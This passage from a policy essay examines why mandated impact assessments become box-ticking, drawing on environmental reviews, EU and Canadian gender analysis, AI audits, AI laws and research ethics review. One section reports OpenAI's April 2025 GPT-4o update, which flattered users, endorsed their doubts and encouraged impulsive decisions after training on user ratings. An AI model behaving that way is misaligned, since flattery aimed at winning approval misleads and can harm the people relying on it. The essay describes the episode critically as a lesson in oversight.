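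Agencies also try to avoid the full statement by finding that a project will have no significant impact. They often justify that finding by promising protective measures that keep the expected harm below the level at which the Act requires a statement. A highway agency might promise to restore a wetland next to a new road. Karkkainen saw an accidental benefit in this, because agencies have to make their projects less harmful to avoid the paperwork. But the Act did not require anyone to monitor the project afterwards, so nobody could be sure that the wetland recovered or that the harm stayed below the threshold.

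Karkkainen proposed that agencies monitor actual effects and adjust protective measures when the results differ from the forecast. The forecast would then only need to be good enough to show what to measure and when to step in. This approach suits AI models well because a company can change or withdraw a model after release.

But a promise to adapt later can become an excuse to approve a project now. Once a road is open or a model has millions of users, the people who depend on it will resist changes, and the agency or company will have money at stake. So even with monitoring, somebody needs the power to insist on a correction.

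### Lessons that arrived too late in the EU

*Ex Ante and Ex Post Evaluations* (Mergaert and Minto, 2015) examined gender mainstreaming in ten evaluation documents covering EU research programmes from 1998 onwards and found "no clear thread of policy learning over time". EU research funding should have been a good place to learn about gender mainstreaming, because the European Commission had evaluated its research programmes for decades and researchers regarded the field as one of the more successful areas for gender equality.

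Part of the problem was timing. The EU funds research in programmes that last several years, and the 2002–2006 programme required its largest projects to have a gender action plan. The next programme, which began in 2007, dropped this requirement. Three evaluations of the earlier programme, two of them specifically about gender, appeared in 2008 and 2009, too late to influence the decision. In one, the evaluators called the removal of the plans an "unfortunate example of simplification".

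However, an expert panel evaluating the programmes had also reported in 2004 that they needed simpler rules. So the Commission did learn from its evaluators, but it acted on the lesson about red tape and not the one about gender. Leaders can learn from evaluations that a measure worked and that it was a burden, but they still have to decide which matters more.

*Policy evaluation and gender mainstreaming in the European Union* (Minto, Mergaert and Bustelo, 2020) extended the analysis to 13 evaluations and found that the timing had not improved. In 2017 the Commission carried out a general evaluation of its Horizon 2020 research programme, using 38 studies as evidence. It had also set up an expert group to evaluate gender equality in the programme. The group had ten weeks, including the Christmas break, to deliver a five-page summary for the general evaluation. It finished its full report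 four months later, after the general evaluators had completed theirs. The general evaluators nevertheless concluded that the programme "leads by example in gender", which Minto and colleagues consider poorly founded.

The data were also poor. The Commission systematically collected detailed information on women's participation during the 2002–2006 programme but stopped in the next one. It counted the projects that considered gender in the research itself by relying on project leaders to tick a box. Most evaluators concentrated on the number of women scientists, which was the easiest of the programme's three gender goals to measure. They paid less consistent attention to women's role in decision-making and to whether the research met the needs of both sexes.

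Minto and colleagues think the Commission uses evaluation mainly to show that it spent public money well, and puts much less effort into learning how its procedures work. They recommend keeping the same gender goals and comparable data from one programme to the next, and including gender experts in every evaluation. These proposals are sensible, but missing feedback is probably not the root of the problem here. In a separate comparison, *Gender Mainstreaming and Evaluation in the EU*, Minto and Mergaert (2018) found that the Commission had dedicated evaluation staff, common guidelines, quality control and a public database of results, while gender mainstreaming had no comparable system and no incentives or sanctions. The Commission also paid for an evaluation of its 2006–2010 gender equality plan but did not publish it. The incentive view explains the gap better, because an organisation with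 this much capacity to evaluate could have checked its gender work if its leaders had wanted to know the answer.

Policy can also improve without a feedback loop. Although the impact assessment for Horizon 2020 discussed gender mainly as an administrative cost, the programme had stronger gender provisions than its predecessor. Mergaert and Minto attribute the change to pressure from outside groups. The current programme, Horizon Europe, goes further by making gender equality plans mandatory, but *Mainstreaming gender in Horizon Europe* (Dell'Aquila and Nyoka, 2025) reports that progress remains slow.

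### Canada's three audits

Canada is the best case for judging what a mandate can do on its own, because the same auditors examined the government's gender analysis before and after it became compulsory. The government committed to the analysis in 1995, but in 2009 the Office of the Auditor General found that many departments were not doing it. In 2015 the auditors found that important barriers remained, including the lack of a government-wide requirement, tight deadlines, and too little senior management review and departmental capacity.

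The government then removed the two barriers that a rule could remove. In 2016 it made gender analysis mandatory in proposals to cabinet and in submissions to the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that approves spending. The guidance for submissions did not always make this clear. From 2017, senior managers had to attest that a cabinet proposal included all the required elements, including gender analysis, but the attestation did not cover the quality of the analysis.

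The Privy Council Office reads these documents for cabinet proposals and the Treasury Board's secretariat reads them for spending, so both were well placed to learn which departments did the analysis well. When the auditors returned in 2022, they found that the Privy Council Office had sampled the proposals only three times since 2015, and too unsystematically to show whether any department was improving. The secretariat did better once, when it reviewed 250 of the 366 submissions made between September 2016 and June 2017, checking the quality of the analysis and looking for barriers. It never repeated the review, so Canada has no later results to compare with this baseline from the first year of the mandate.

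The secretariat's analysts did question departments about weak analyses, but mostly informally and without keeping records. The auditors had recommended in 2009 that the central agencies document this questioning. The agencies also did not consistently share what they learned with Women and Gender Equality Canada, the department that trains the rest of the government. That department ran an annual survey on how the analysis was going but published the results only once.

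The secretariat could still approve proposals with weak analyses, because it adjusted its expectations based on how predictable a programme's effects were, whether good methods and data existed, and whether everything was ready before ministers needed to decide. Each allowance is reasonable for a single proposal, but together they meant a department could get approval partly because it had no data, which gave it little reason to collect any for the next proposal.

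Many programmes then ran without collecting the data either. In the six departmental reports the auditors examined, more than half of the 76 programmes lacked defined data or a strategy for collecting them. The six reports were not a random sample, but departments could choose at the time whether to report a programme's results by gender, and did not have to explain an omission.

The analysis also often came late. In a 2021 survey, only 39% of departments and agencies said they did it more than 60% of the time when first defining the problem, the stage at which it can most easily change a policy. The other 61% would include a department that did it at that stage half the time. The survey was voluntary and self-reported, so actual practice may be worse. Of the respondents, 77% blamed a lack of time or capacity.

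The Canadian mandate produced the analysis on file and the manager's attestation that it required, but it did not make anyone check whether the analyses were improving or whether policies were fairer as a result. Nobody measured either of these, so we can't conclude that the mandate failed to improve them. Karen Hogan, Canada's Auditor General, told a Senate committee in September 2022 that many of the unresolved recommendations dated back to 2009.

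### What Canada has done since 2022

The government accepted the auditors' recommendations and promised to close the gap between the agencies. Under the plan described in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Follow-up Study of Gender Based Plus Analysis in the Government of Canada* (2026), both central agencies were to start sending Women and Gender Equality Canada their observations on the quality of the analyses by September 2023. The secretariat was to do so every year. The Privy Council Office would also help departments earlier in the drafting of selected proposals.

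At a hearing in November 2023, officials talked mostly about their activities. They estimated that 250,000 to 300,000 public servants, parliamentarians and ministers' staff had taken training in gender analysis, and they described new guidance and a forthcoming collection of good examples. They also defended the gaps in the data. Graham Flack, the secretary of the Treasury Board, said that to check whether Parks Canada's booking service treated everyone equally, the government would have to ask people for their race and sexual orientation when they reserved a campsite. Many people would object, and some feedback is not worth the loss of privacy, but a voluntary survey of a few thousand campers might answer the same question.

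The committee published its report in February 2026, more than two years after the hearing, and still relied on the 2022 audit for its findings. It asked for seven progress reports by 30 June 2026. In one of them, the central agencies had to give specific examples of how better feedback had led departments to strengthen their analysis. This is more useful than another count of people trained, but agencies that choose their own examples will choose favourable ones. Repeating the 2017 review with the same criteria would be more informative and would require reading only a few hundred documents.

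Outsiders cannot do this review themselves. Canada publishes the answers to its separate questionnaire on automated decision systems, but the gender analysis of a bill is secret because it is part of a cabinet proposal. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts recommended that the government give Parliament the results of the analysis with each bill, "while respecting all provisions for cabinet confidence". That exception could easily cover most of the results.

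### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

An AI company can compare its expectations with results in days, but it can also learn from the wrong results. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version turned out to be far too sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

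The cause was partly a feedback loop. In training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to score higher. For this update it added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI concluded that the new score had weakened the influence of the main one, which had limited flattery. The company had collected plenty of data on what happened after release, as the learning view recommends, but the data measured whether users approved of an answer, not whether it was good for them.

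OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before the launch, and the best warning came from the least formal one.

| Check before launch | Result | Could it detect flattery? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Good | No, because none of the launch tests measured it |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Poorly, because people often enjoy flattery |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off | Partly, because they noticed its tone and style but did not specifically report flattery |

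OpenAI decided to launch an update that had good test results and happy users, even though a few experts had a bad feeling about it. It later called this the wrong decision. The company had already discussed the risk of flattery internally, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged flattery, but new versions did not have to pass a test for it.

The company finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. This was a quick correction by the standards of the European Commission or the Canadian government. The problem was also easy to notice, because a user could see the flattery in a single conversation and post a screenshot. If the update had made the model give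 slightly worse medical advice to women, no single conversation would have revealed it.

OpenAI then changed its launch process. It said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a flawed personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It also planned to add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try new versions before full release, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

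The testers' part of the assessment had been close to a ritual, because no rule allowed their unease to stop the launch. OpenAI wrote such a rule after their unease proved justified, which supports the claim that assessors earn respect when people see that they were right. But it took a public embarrassment to draw attention back to the testers' warning, and a company that relies on embarrassment will learn only about failures that the public notices. The account also comes from OpenAI itself, and it describes a promise to block launches, which is weaker evidence than an actual decision to block one.

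### Reporting incidents after release

Governments have begun to require AI companies to report what goes wrong after release. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the authorities. The Act also requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to monitor them in use and report serious incidents, but in practice this depends on the high-risk rules, which have been postponed. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

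These laws define incidents narrowly. California's definition covers events such as a death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. The EU's covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law. The flattering version of GPT-4o would not have met California's definition, and it would have met the EU's only if somebody could link it to one of those harms. A small change for the worse that affects hundreds of millions of people may never produce a reportable incident.

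Incident reports also can't show how common a problem is. If a company reports five serious incidents one year and ten the next, its systems may have become more dangerous, more people may have used them, or its staff may have become better at noticing incidents. To tell these apart, a regulator needs to know how much people used the systems and how hard the company looked for incidents. This problem is worse for the public AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news reports and so tends to miss harms that journalists don't hear about.

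Incident reporting is best at revealing rare and dramatic failures. Checking whether an assessment was right usually requires routine monitoring, in which someone records the expected error rate for each group of users before launch and measures the actual rate afterwards, whether or not anyone has complained.

### How little is known about systems in use

Very few people do this kind of monitoring and publish the results. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) found fewer than 20 independent audits or assessments published in the past decade of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone, but little public information exists on which are still running or how well they work.

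Galdon Clavell and Magaard also argue that the new government AI safety institutes will not fill the gap, because they concentrate on the most advanced models and have no mandate to monitor systems after deployment. They want development banks and charities to require independent evaluation of the AI projects they fund. They work with Eticas, which carries out such evaluations, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their count may also have missed some audits in regions where they had few contacts, but only a very large undercount would change the overall result.

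One of the Eticas audits shows what comparing a model's scores with outcomes can reveal. A Latin American government used a model to score 3.9 million children for their risk of having their rights violated. Its developers reported an accuracy measure of 0.94 out of 1, which describes how well the model ranks children overall. The auditors looked at the children whom the authorities had separated from their families, about 3 in every 1,000, and found that the model had flagged 73% of them. The model flagged the top 5% of scores, so in a group of 10,000 children it would flag 500, including about 22 of the 30 who were later separated, and miss the other eight. A social worker told that the model was "94% accurate" might well have ignored the eight it missed.

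Separation from the family was also the wrong outcome to check against. The developers chose it because it was the easiest of five candidates to predict, but many children suffer serious abuse without the authorities intervening. A model that learns from past interventions will send social workers to the kind of families they already visit. More data of this sort would improve its predictions of what the agency does, but wouldn't help it find the children the agency overlooks.

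Eticas delivered the audit in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. As a result, Galdon Clavell and Magaard could not say whether the government acted on any of the recommendations. The audit finally checked the forecasts, but caseworkers, families and other governments considering a similar model could not learn from the results.

An audit of Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be deteriorating, turned out better because its sponsor, the Inter-American Development Bank, published it in 2021. The auditors compared the system's predictions with what happened to patients, using 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 68% of warnings about men were correct, compared with 39% of warnings about women. The system was also more likely to miss women in danger than men in danger in that age group. The hospital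 already held the records needed for this comparison, so repeating it every year and after every change to the model would cost little.

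## The views that mandates cost too much, or work better than they look

Most assessments cost more than repeating the Brazilian hospital audit would, and remedies for box-ticking, such as stricter reviewers and more monitoring, usually add to the cost. Some critics think these remedies make the problem worse, because governments already require assessments of far too many things. Others think evaluators have exaggerated the problem by judging the final document, when most useful changes happen before anyone writes it.

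### Spreading attention too thin

The cost argument is stronger when fewer AI systems are harmful. In the earlier example, where 5% were harmful, obeying the test improved the average launch decision by 3.05. But if only 1% are harmful, a flagged system has only about a 7.5% chance of being harmful, which is still below the roughly 9% at which cancelling becomes worthwhile. No test result would then justify cancelling a launch, so the assessment is box-ticking.

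Suppose a government has 100 riskier systems and 900 safer ones, and each assessment costs 1. Assessing all of them costs 1,000 and improves decisions by a total of 305. Assessing only the riskier systems achieves the same improvement at a cost of 100.

Broad mandates also compete for the same people's time. Risby and Todd credit the remark about having fifty priorities to a Swiss evaluation, but their footnote cites a Swedish one. The Swiss agency's evaluators did describe the problem, saying that new themes kept arriving "without anything being removed from the plate". In Canada, evaluators blamed the patchy use of gender analysis partly on the paperwork project managers already had. Of 63 Norwegian evaluation reports, 38 did not mention gender, and the reviewers thought one reason was that the evaluators' own instructions were overloaded.

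Targets can make this worse by rewarding volume. According to the Asian Development Bank's *Mainstreaming Gender in Project Design and Implementation* (2019), the bank wanted 75% of its projects to include at least some gender elements by 2030, and 55% to meet a stricter standard. Nearly all its projects met the first standard by 2023, so that target gave staff no reason to do more. Even under the second target, a routine project that meets the standard counts as much as an important one.

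Risby and Todd suggest concentrating on education and health, where gender work has gone best, and then adding areas such as microfinance or labour market policy. They admit that for most agencies this would largely mean business as usual. Their approach would save effort, but a mandate probably adds least in sectors where staff already see the point of the analysis. It would be better to choose sectors by how likely an assessment is to change a decision, which might mean starting with roads.

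### Britain drops the form but keeps the duty

The British government tried a different way of saving effort. Since 2011, the Equality Act has required public bodies to have "due regard" to equality when they make decisions. The Act does not require a written assessment, but departments commonly produced one to show they had complied. In November 2012 the prime minister, David Cameron, told business leaders he was "calling time" on equality impact assessments. He said capable officials already considered equality while making policy and did not need "all this extra tick-box stuff".

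This is a reasonable response if the paperwork view is right, because removing a useless document loses nothing. But Cameron's confidence in officials fits poorly with the record of gender mainstreaming, where officials often ignored equality when nobody asked about it. A government-commissioned review reported in 2013 that it was too early to judge the duty's effect, and that the evidence on its costs and benefits was inconclusive.

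The announcement also changed less than it seemed to. People could still challenge a decision in court by arguing that officials had ignored equality, and a written analysis was still the easiest defence, so many departments kept producing these analyses. Researchers would have to compare decisions before and after 2012 to find out whether policies suffered where departments stopped, and it is harder to see what officials considered without the documents.

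### Long environmental reviews and the Seven County case

Critics who find mandated assessments too burdensome most often cite the US National Environmental Policy Act. The White House's environmental council found in 2020 that full impact statements took four and a half years on average, and that the final versions averaged more than 600 pages. The reviews caused only part of this delay, because agencies were often waiting for funding or other permits at the same time. But delay can also harm the environment, since opponents can use the same procedure against a solar farm as against a coal mine.

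The libertarian Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* argues that some lower courts had turned a purely procedural duty into "a powerful tool to defeat major infrastructure projects". The case concerned a railway of about 88 miles that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal board that regulates railways had approved it after preparing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court overturned the approval, partly because it thought the board should have looked harder at the oil drilling the line would encourage and the refining that would follow.

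On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. It held that the board did not have to consider the drilling or the refining, as Buffa, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) explain in *US Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Review Under NEPA*. The law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision*, adds that judges must defer to agencies on how they carry out these reviews, and that a court can leave an approval in force while an agency corrects a flawed review.

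The ruling should reduce the cost of reviews, but it also weakens the main hard incentive behind them, the fear of losing in court. An agency might then write a shorter and more useful statement, or put less effort into reducing a project's harm. Either could shorten the document, so a fall in page counts after 2025 would not show which had happened.

The case also shows why it is hard to decide what an assessment should cover. Requiring an agency to analyze effects it has no authority to prevent invites box-ticking, because the agency can do little with the analysis. But the drilling and refining may well affect the environment more than the track does, and if each agency studies only the part it controls, possibly nobody will consider the whole.

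### AI laws that lawmakers cut back before they applied

Legislators have recently accepted much of the argument that AI mandates cost too much. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. The delay covers the fundamental rights impact assessment. The Omnibus gives mostly practical reasons: technical standards were late, countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities, and keeping the original date would have significantly raised compliance costs.

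The amendment also reduces duplication. An organisation that has already assessed a system under data protection law can refer to that assessment, or copy the relevant parts into the new one. This is sensible where the questions overlap, but it makes it easy to treat fundamental rights as a privacy matter. An assessor can carefully describe how a welfare office stores personal data and still learn little about whether its software wrongly denies people benefits.

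EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, calls the change a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". Under a loophole for older systems, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, from a civil liberties group, predicts that providers will rush non-compliant systems to market for this reason. The loophole also discourages repairs, because a significant redesign after the deadline would bring the system under the full rules.

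Colorado went further and dropped its assessment duty. Its 2024 AI law would have required organisations using high-risk systems to complete an annual impact assessment. Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law’s Major Rewrite Means for Employers* says the law's breadth caused much of the concern, since it covered tools for hiring, promotion, pay and performance management. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and xAI challenged it in federal court.

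On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act, described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). From January 2027, organisations will have transparency and documentation duties when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision, and the people affected will have certain rights. The duties that the legislature removed included the annual assessments and reasonable care to prevent discrimination, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026).

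Individual rights are a poor substitute for an assessment. They may help a rejected job applicant get an explanation, but an applicant who sees only their own rejection cannot tell whether the tool rejects older people more often.

The changes came before anyone had to complete an assessment under either law. They therefore show that lawmakers expected the assessments to be expensive or hard to carry out, but not what the assessments would have achieved.

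### Changes that happen before the final document

Defenders of impact assessment think such cost estimates leave out most of the benefit. Developers who expect awkward questions about a problem may fix it beforehand or not propose the project at all, and an evaluator who compares the final document with the decision will see neither.

In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor described how this worked in the US Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers. Environmental specialists inside the agencies had little power of their own, but they could persuade engineers to alter a plan because outsiders might otherwise criticise it or sue. If Taylor was right, the Seven County ruling may weaken these specialists even in projects that nobody would have taken to court.

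Researchers have looked for similar effects in Europe. Wood and Jones (1997) studied 40 British planning applications that had undergone environmental assessment and concluded that the assessments' effect on decisions was gradual rather than revolutionary. A 2007 review by Jay and colleagues likewise judged the influence of environmental assessment on planning decisions fairly weak. In Denmark, Nielsen, Christensen and Kørnøv (2005) found that developers often changed their projects while the authorities were still deciding whether to require a full assessment. This supports the defenders' claim about timing, since a study of completed assessments would miss those changes.

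Counting changes to projects can also exaggerate what an assessment achieved. Developers alter their plans to save money, satisfy neighbours or meet other planning rules. If 60% of large projects would change during planning without an assessment, a study that finds changes in 60% of assessed projects has found no effect. Comparing assessed projects with those that did not need an assessment doesn't solve this, because the latter are usually smaller and less controversial and would probably have changed less anyway.

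Projects that developers never proposed cause the opposite error, because studies of applications cannot count them. Researchers can detect some early effects by looking at projects close to a legal threshold. Suppose a country requires a full assessment for wind farms with 20 or more turbines. If developers propose many farms with 19 turbines and very few with 20 or 21, the rule is clearly changing projects, though it may not be improving them. A developer might stay under the threshold by removing the turbine nearest to a nesting site, which reduces the harm, or by splitting a 38-turbine farm into two applications, which only avoids the assessment.

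### The Asian Development Bank's gender action plans

The defenders' best evidence from gender mainstreaming comes from the Asian Development Bank. Its gender action plans turn the analysis into activities and targets for a particular project, such as training a certain number of women to manage an irrigation scheme. *Gender Action Plans and Gender Equality Results* (Hunt, Lateef and Thomas, 2007) assessed what the bank's projects had achieved for women. The bank's briefing note on this kind of assessment, *Project Gender Action Plans*, covers 12 loans in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Nepal and Pakistan. Five were for rural development, four for health and education, and three for government reform. The note concludes that the plans helped bring women practical benefits and change relations between women and men.

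This evidence is valuable because it concerns results, which most evaluations of mainstreaming did not measure. A plan with named activities would plausibly achieve more than a general analysis, since project staff know what to do. But 12 loans in three very different fields are too few to separate the effect of a plan from other differences between the projects. The bank's gender division, which published the 2007 study, also had an interest in showing that its method worked.

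Selection is a bigger problem. The bank requires an action plan for projects in its two highest gender categories, where staff already intend to do the most for women. Suppose the plans have no effect, and health and education projects succeed 70% of the time while infrastructure projects succeed 30% of the time. If staff write plans mainly for health and education, projects with plans will still succeed more often than projects without them.

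| Type of project | With a plan | Successful | Without a plan | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and education | 40 | 28 | 10 | 7 |
| Infrastructure | 10 | 3 | 40 | 12 |
| Total | 50 | 31 (62%) | 50 | 19 (38%) |

Projects with a plan appear to do much better, although the plans contributed nothing. Comparing projects within the same sector would remove this error but not the effect of keen managers, who are more likely to write a good plan and would probably achieve more for women even without one.

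The Asian Development Bank's current project ratings also cannot show whether having a plan leads to more equality. According to the bank's *Mainstreaming Gender in ADB's Project Cycle* (2025), a project's success depends partly on completing at least 80% of the activities in its own action plan and meeting a similar share of its numerical targets. These criteria fairly test whether staff did what they promised, but a project with ten easy targets can score better than one with ten ambitious ones.

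Assessments of the plans were less favourable outside the gender division. Risby and Todd found that action plans across the aid agencies had not consistently produced the intended benefits. At the Asian Development Bank, they reported, plans written at the design stage were still difficult to connect to the work that followed.

The bank could run a fairer test by choosing similar projects in one sector and randomly giving half of them help with writing and following an action plan. Evaluators could then measure the same outcomes in both groups, regardless of each project's own targets.

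### How many systems to assess

Both dissenting views can be partly right. The cost critics have a good case against requiring a full assessment of every system, and the defenders are right that a clean final report may not show useful changes. They disagree mainly about how many systems a mandate should cover.

Of the 1,000 systems in the example, the 100 riskier ones include about five harmful ones, while the 900 safer ones include about nine. A mandate limited to the riskier group is efficient, but it leaves out the group that contains most of the harmful systems. Defenders of broad mandates would argue that those nine justify covering every system.

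A short, cheap screening form might lead teams to repair some of the harmful systems. Suppose it costs 0.1 per system, or 90 for all 900. The form detects no faults, but some teams look for faults and repair them because a bad answer could lead to a full assessment. Each harmful system repaired is worth 110, since a loss of 100 becomes a gain of 10. The form is therefore worth its cost if teams repair at least one of every 11 harmful systems because of it. Full assessments of all 900 would cost 900, so teams would have to repair about ten of every 11 to justify them.

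The case for a broad but light duty depends on how often people fix problems because they expect scrutiny. It also depends on full assessments being common and demanding enough for teams to worry about them, since a screening form that never leads to one is only paperwork.

The rule for triggering a full assessment matters as much as the number of systems it covers. Lawmakers can base the rule on something measurable, such as the size of a project, or on a judgement, such as whether a tool "materially influences" a decision. An organisation can avoid a measurable rule by staying just below the threshold, but an inspector can check the measurement. A rule based on judgement can cover a small system with serious effects, but the organisation usually makes the judgement itself and would rather avoid the work. The EU mostly starts from a list of uses, while AI companies tend to rely on a model's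 capabilities.

### When screening waves most cases through

Screening can reserve detailed assessment for a few decisions. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported an official estimate that about 95% of federal environmental reviews fell into categories that agencies had exempted in advance. Fewer than 5% required a short assessment, and fewer than 1% required a full impact statement. The years of delay that critics describe therefore affect a small share of federal decisions, though that share includes some of the largest projects.

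A high exemption rate is fine if the exempted projects are harmless, as repainting an office usually is. The rate is more worrying when the people who would have to do the assessment exempt themselves case by case, as the European Commission's departments did with the green star.

The EU's AI Act similarly lets a company decide that a system meant for one of the listed high-risk uses poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow clerical task. The company must record its reasons before selling the system, show them to the authorities on request, and enter the system in an EU database. The July 2026 amendment shortened the database entry but still requires one. These rules clearly improve on New York's hiring law, which lets an employer exempt itself without telling anyone.

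But the Act leaves this screening to the company that sells the system, while the organisation that uses the system must carry out the fundamental rights assessment. If the seller concludes that its system is not high-risk, a city council that buys it has no duty under the Act to assess its effects on residents' rights. The seller may know little about those residents, and it has an interest in offering a product that involves less paperwork.

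Northern Ireland's public bodies use a more open kind of screening. Under a 1998 law, they must consider how their policies affect equality between several groups, including people of different religions and political opinions. The Equality Commission's guidance tells them to carry out a full assessment if the likely effect is major, and to consider changing the policy if the effect is minor. Public bodies publish their screening decisions and must review a decision if somebody raises a concern supported by evidence. The minor category is useful because it lets officials improve a policy without starting a full assessment, but officials can also avoid examining a major effect by classifying it as minor.

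A regulator cannot tell from the share of policies screened out whether officials use such a system honestly, since 95% could be right for one public body and far too high for another. It could find out by having someone else rescreen a random sample of the screened-out cases. If 60 cases were reviewed and none needed a full assessment, the regulator could be fairly confident that officials had wrongly exempted fewer than 5% of the cases they screened out.

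## Does the power to block a launch make assessments count?

The rival explanations of box-ticking differ on whether projects change when someone can reject an assessment, whether they change when the public can read it, and whether a company acts on its own findings when nobody forces it to. The first question is the easiest to study because rejections usually leave a record.

A gate is a point a project cannot pass until someone with the power to refuse has accepted the assessment. On both the incentive view and the paperwork view, a gate should improve the documents, so choosing between the views requires evidence of whether the project itself changed.

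| Case | Who could refuse | When | On what ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research grants at Stanford | The funder, advised by a panel | Before paying the grant | Risks to society that the design ignores |
| AI conference papers | Reviewers, through their scores | After the research | Any fault, including an ethical one |
| British post offices and police cameras | A court, if somebody sues | After the decision | Failure to consider equality or privacy properly |
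| Snapchat's chatbot | The UK privacy regulator | After launch | An inadequate assessment |
| TikTok's rewards and X's Grok | The European Commission | After launch | A missing assessment, or too little done about the risks |
| Proposals for EU laws | A scrutiny board, then the commissioners | Before the proposal | A poor assessment |

### Stanford holds back the money

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review comes close to having the power to block a project, because the university's AI institute does not release grant money until the review is complete. Applicants must write about a page on the risks their project poses to society and how its design will reduce them. After the institute selects proposals on merit, at least two academics from different fields read the statement for each one selected. US universities already had ethics boards, but those protect the people who take part in a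 study, and under federal rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying its results.

In its first year, the panel reviewed six large proposals and 35 small ones (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*). It asked the teams behind all six large proposals and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and it eventually supported all 41 proposals.

That record doesn't prove that the panel would have accepted anything. A panel that rejected one proposal in 20 on average would still have about a 12% chance of rejecting none out of 41. At least one member wanted to veto several projects. But the institute kept the final decision, so the panel could only delay funding and recommend against it.

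Some teams changed their projects in important ways. One team planned to build AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers and pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might concentrate on those least likely to drop out. The team committed to designing for a classroom with a teacher present and to testing the tutors with diverse groups of students. Another team was developing a sensor to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could misuse. That team promised to explain the sensor's privacy features in every paper it published, which is a much weaker safeguard.

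In a survey answered by 23 of the 35 small projects, 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design. If it influenced none of the projects that didn't respond, the share across all 35 would be about 38%. The people who ran the review also wrote the evaluation, though they had outsiders conduct the interviews. Some applicants said they had chosen this grant because of the review, so they may have been unusually receptive to it.

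The interviews are more informative because the interviewers asked for specifics. Of 16 researchers, four could name a concrete change, and two of those changes were significant. One team was considering reorganising its whole project around privacy. Six others expected the review to affect their work later. One researcher said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected, which is a good argument for holding reviews even earlier. Another thought the last round of questions was "busy work" that would not change the research.

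The review also had some effect before the panel read anything. One engineer said the team had spent two hours thinking up harmful uses for its technology to avoid embarrassing itself in front of the panel. Defenders of impact assessment say evaluators miss this kind of benefit.

The panel also had to deal with polished but empty statements, as the paperwork view predicts. Early on, researchers often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began requiring applicants to say what they would do about each risk. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* still required a statement, so researchers have evidently been willing to accept the procedure. But it may no longer change projects, since applicants have had years to learn what the panel likes.

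### When the reviewer loses the power to refuse

AI conferences, by contrast, review research after it is finished. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's largest, reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns. Authors then have a period to reply, and reviewers may raise or lower their scores.

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, followed flagged papers after the conference rejected them or their authors withdrew them. Of the 2,498 flagged papers they found, 1,857 were not accepted, and they traced 446 of those to a later public version. They compared each public version with the original submission to see whether the authors had dealt with the concern.

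| What changed after the ethics flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The researchers also read the full review history of 25 papers. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had flagged a concern. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still change their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Reviewers at a different conference might never learn about the earlier flag.

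This partly supports the incentive view, because authors responded to the reviewers' power and stopped responding when it ended. But many of their concessions were only promises, which is less encouraging about what that power achieves.

The study probably understates the effect of ethics flags. It leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. It also leaves out flagged papers that the conference accepted, where reviewers kept their leverage throughout the review. But some of the 76 changes may have had nothing to do with the flag.

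Stanford's 58% comes from what researchers said about themselves, while the conference's 17% comes from what outsiders could see in papers that had not been accepted. The two figures therefore don't show that early review works over three times as well. Four of the 16 people interviewed at Stanford (25%) could name a concrete change, which is not clearly better than 17% given how small and different the samples are.

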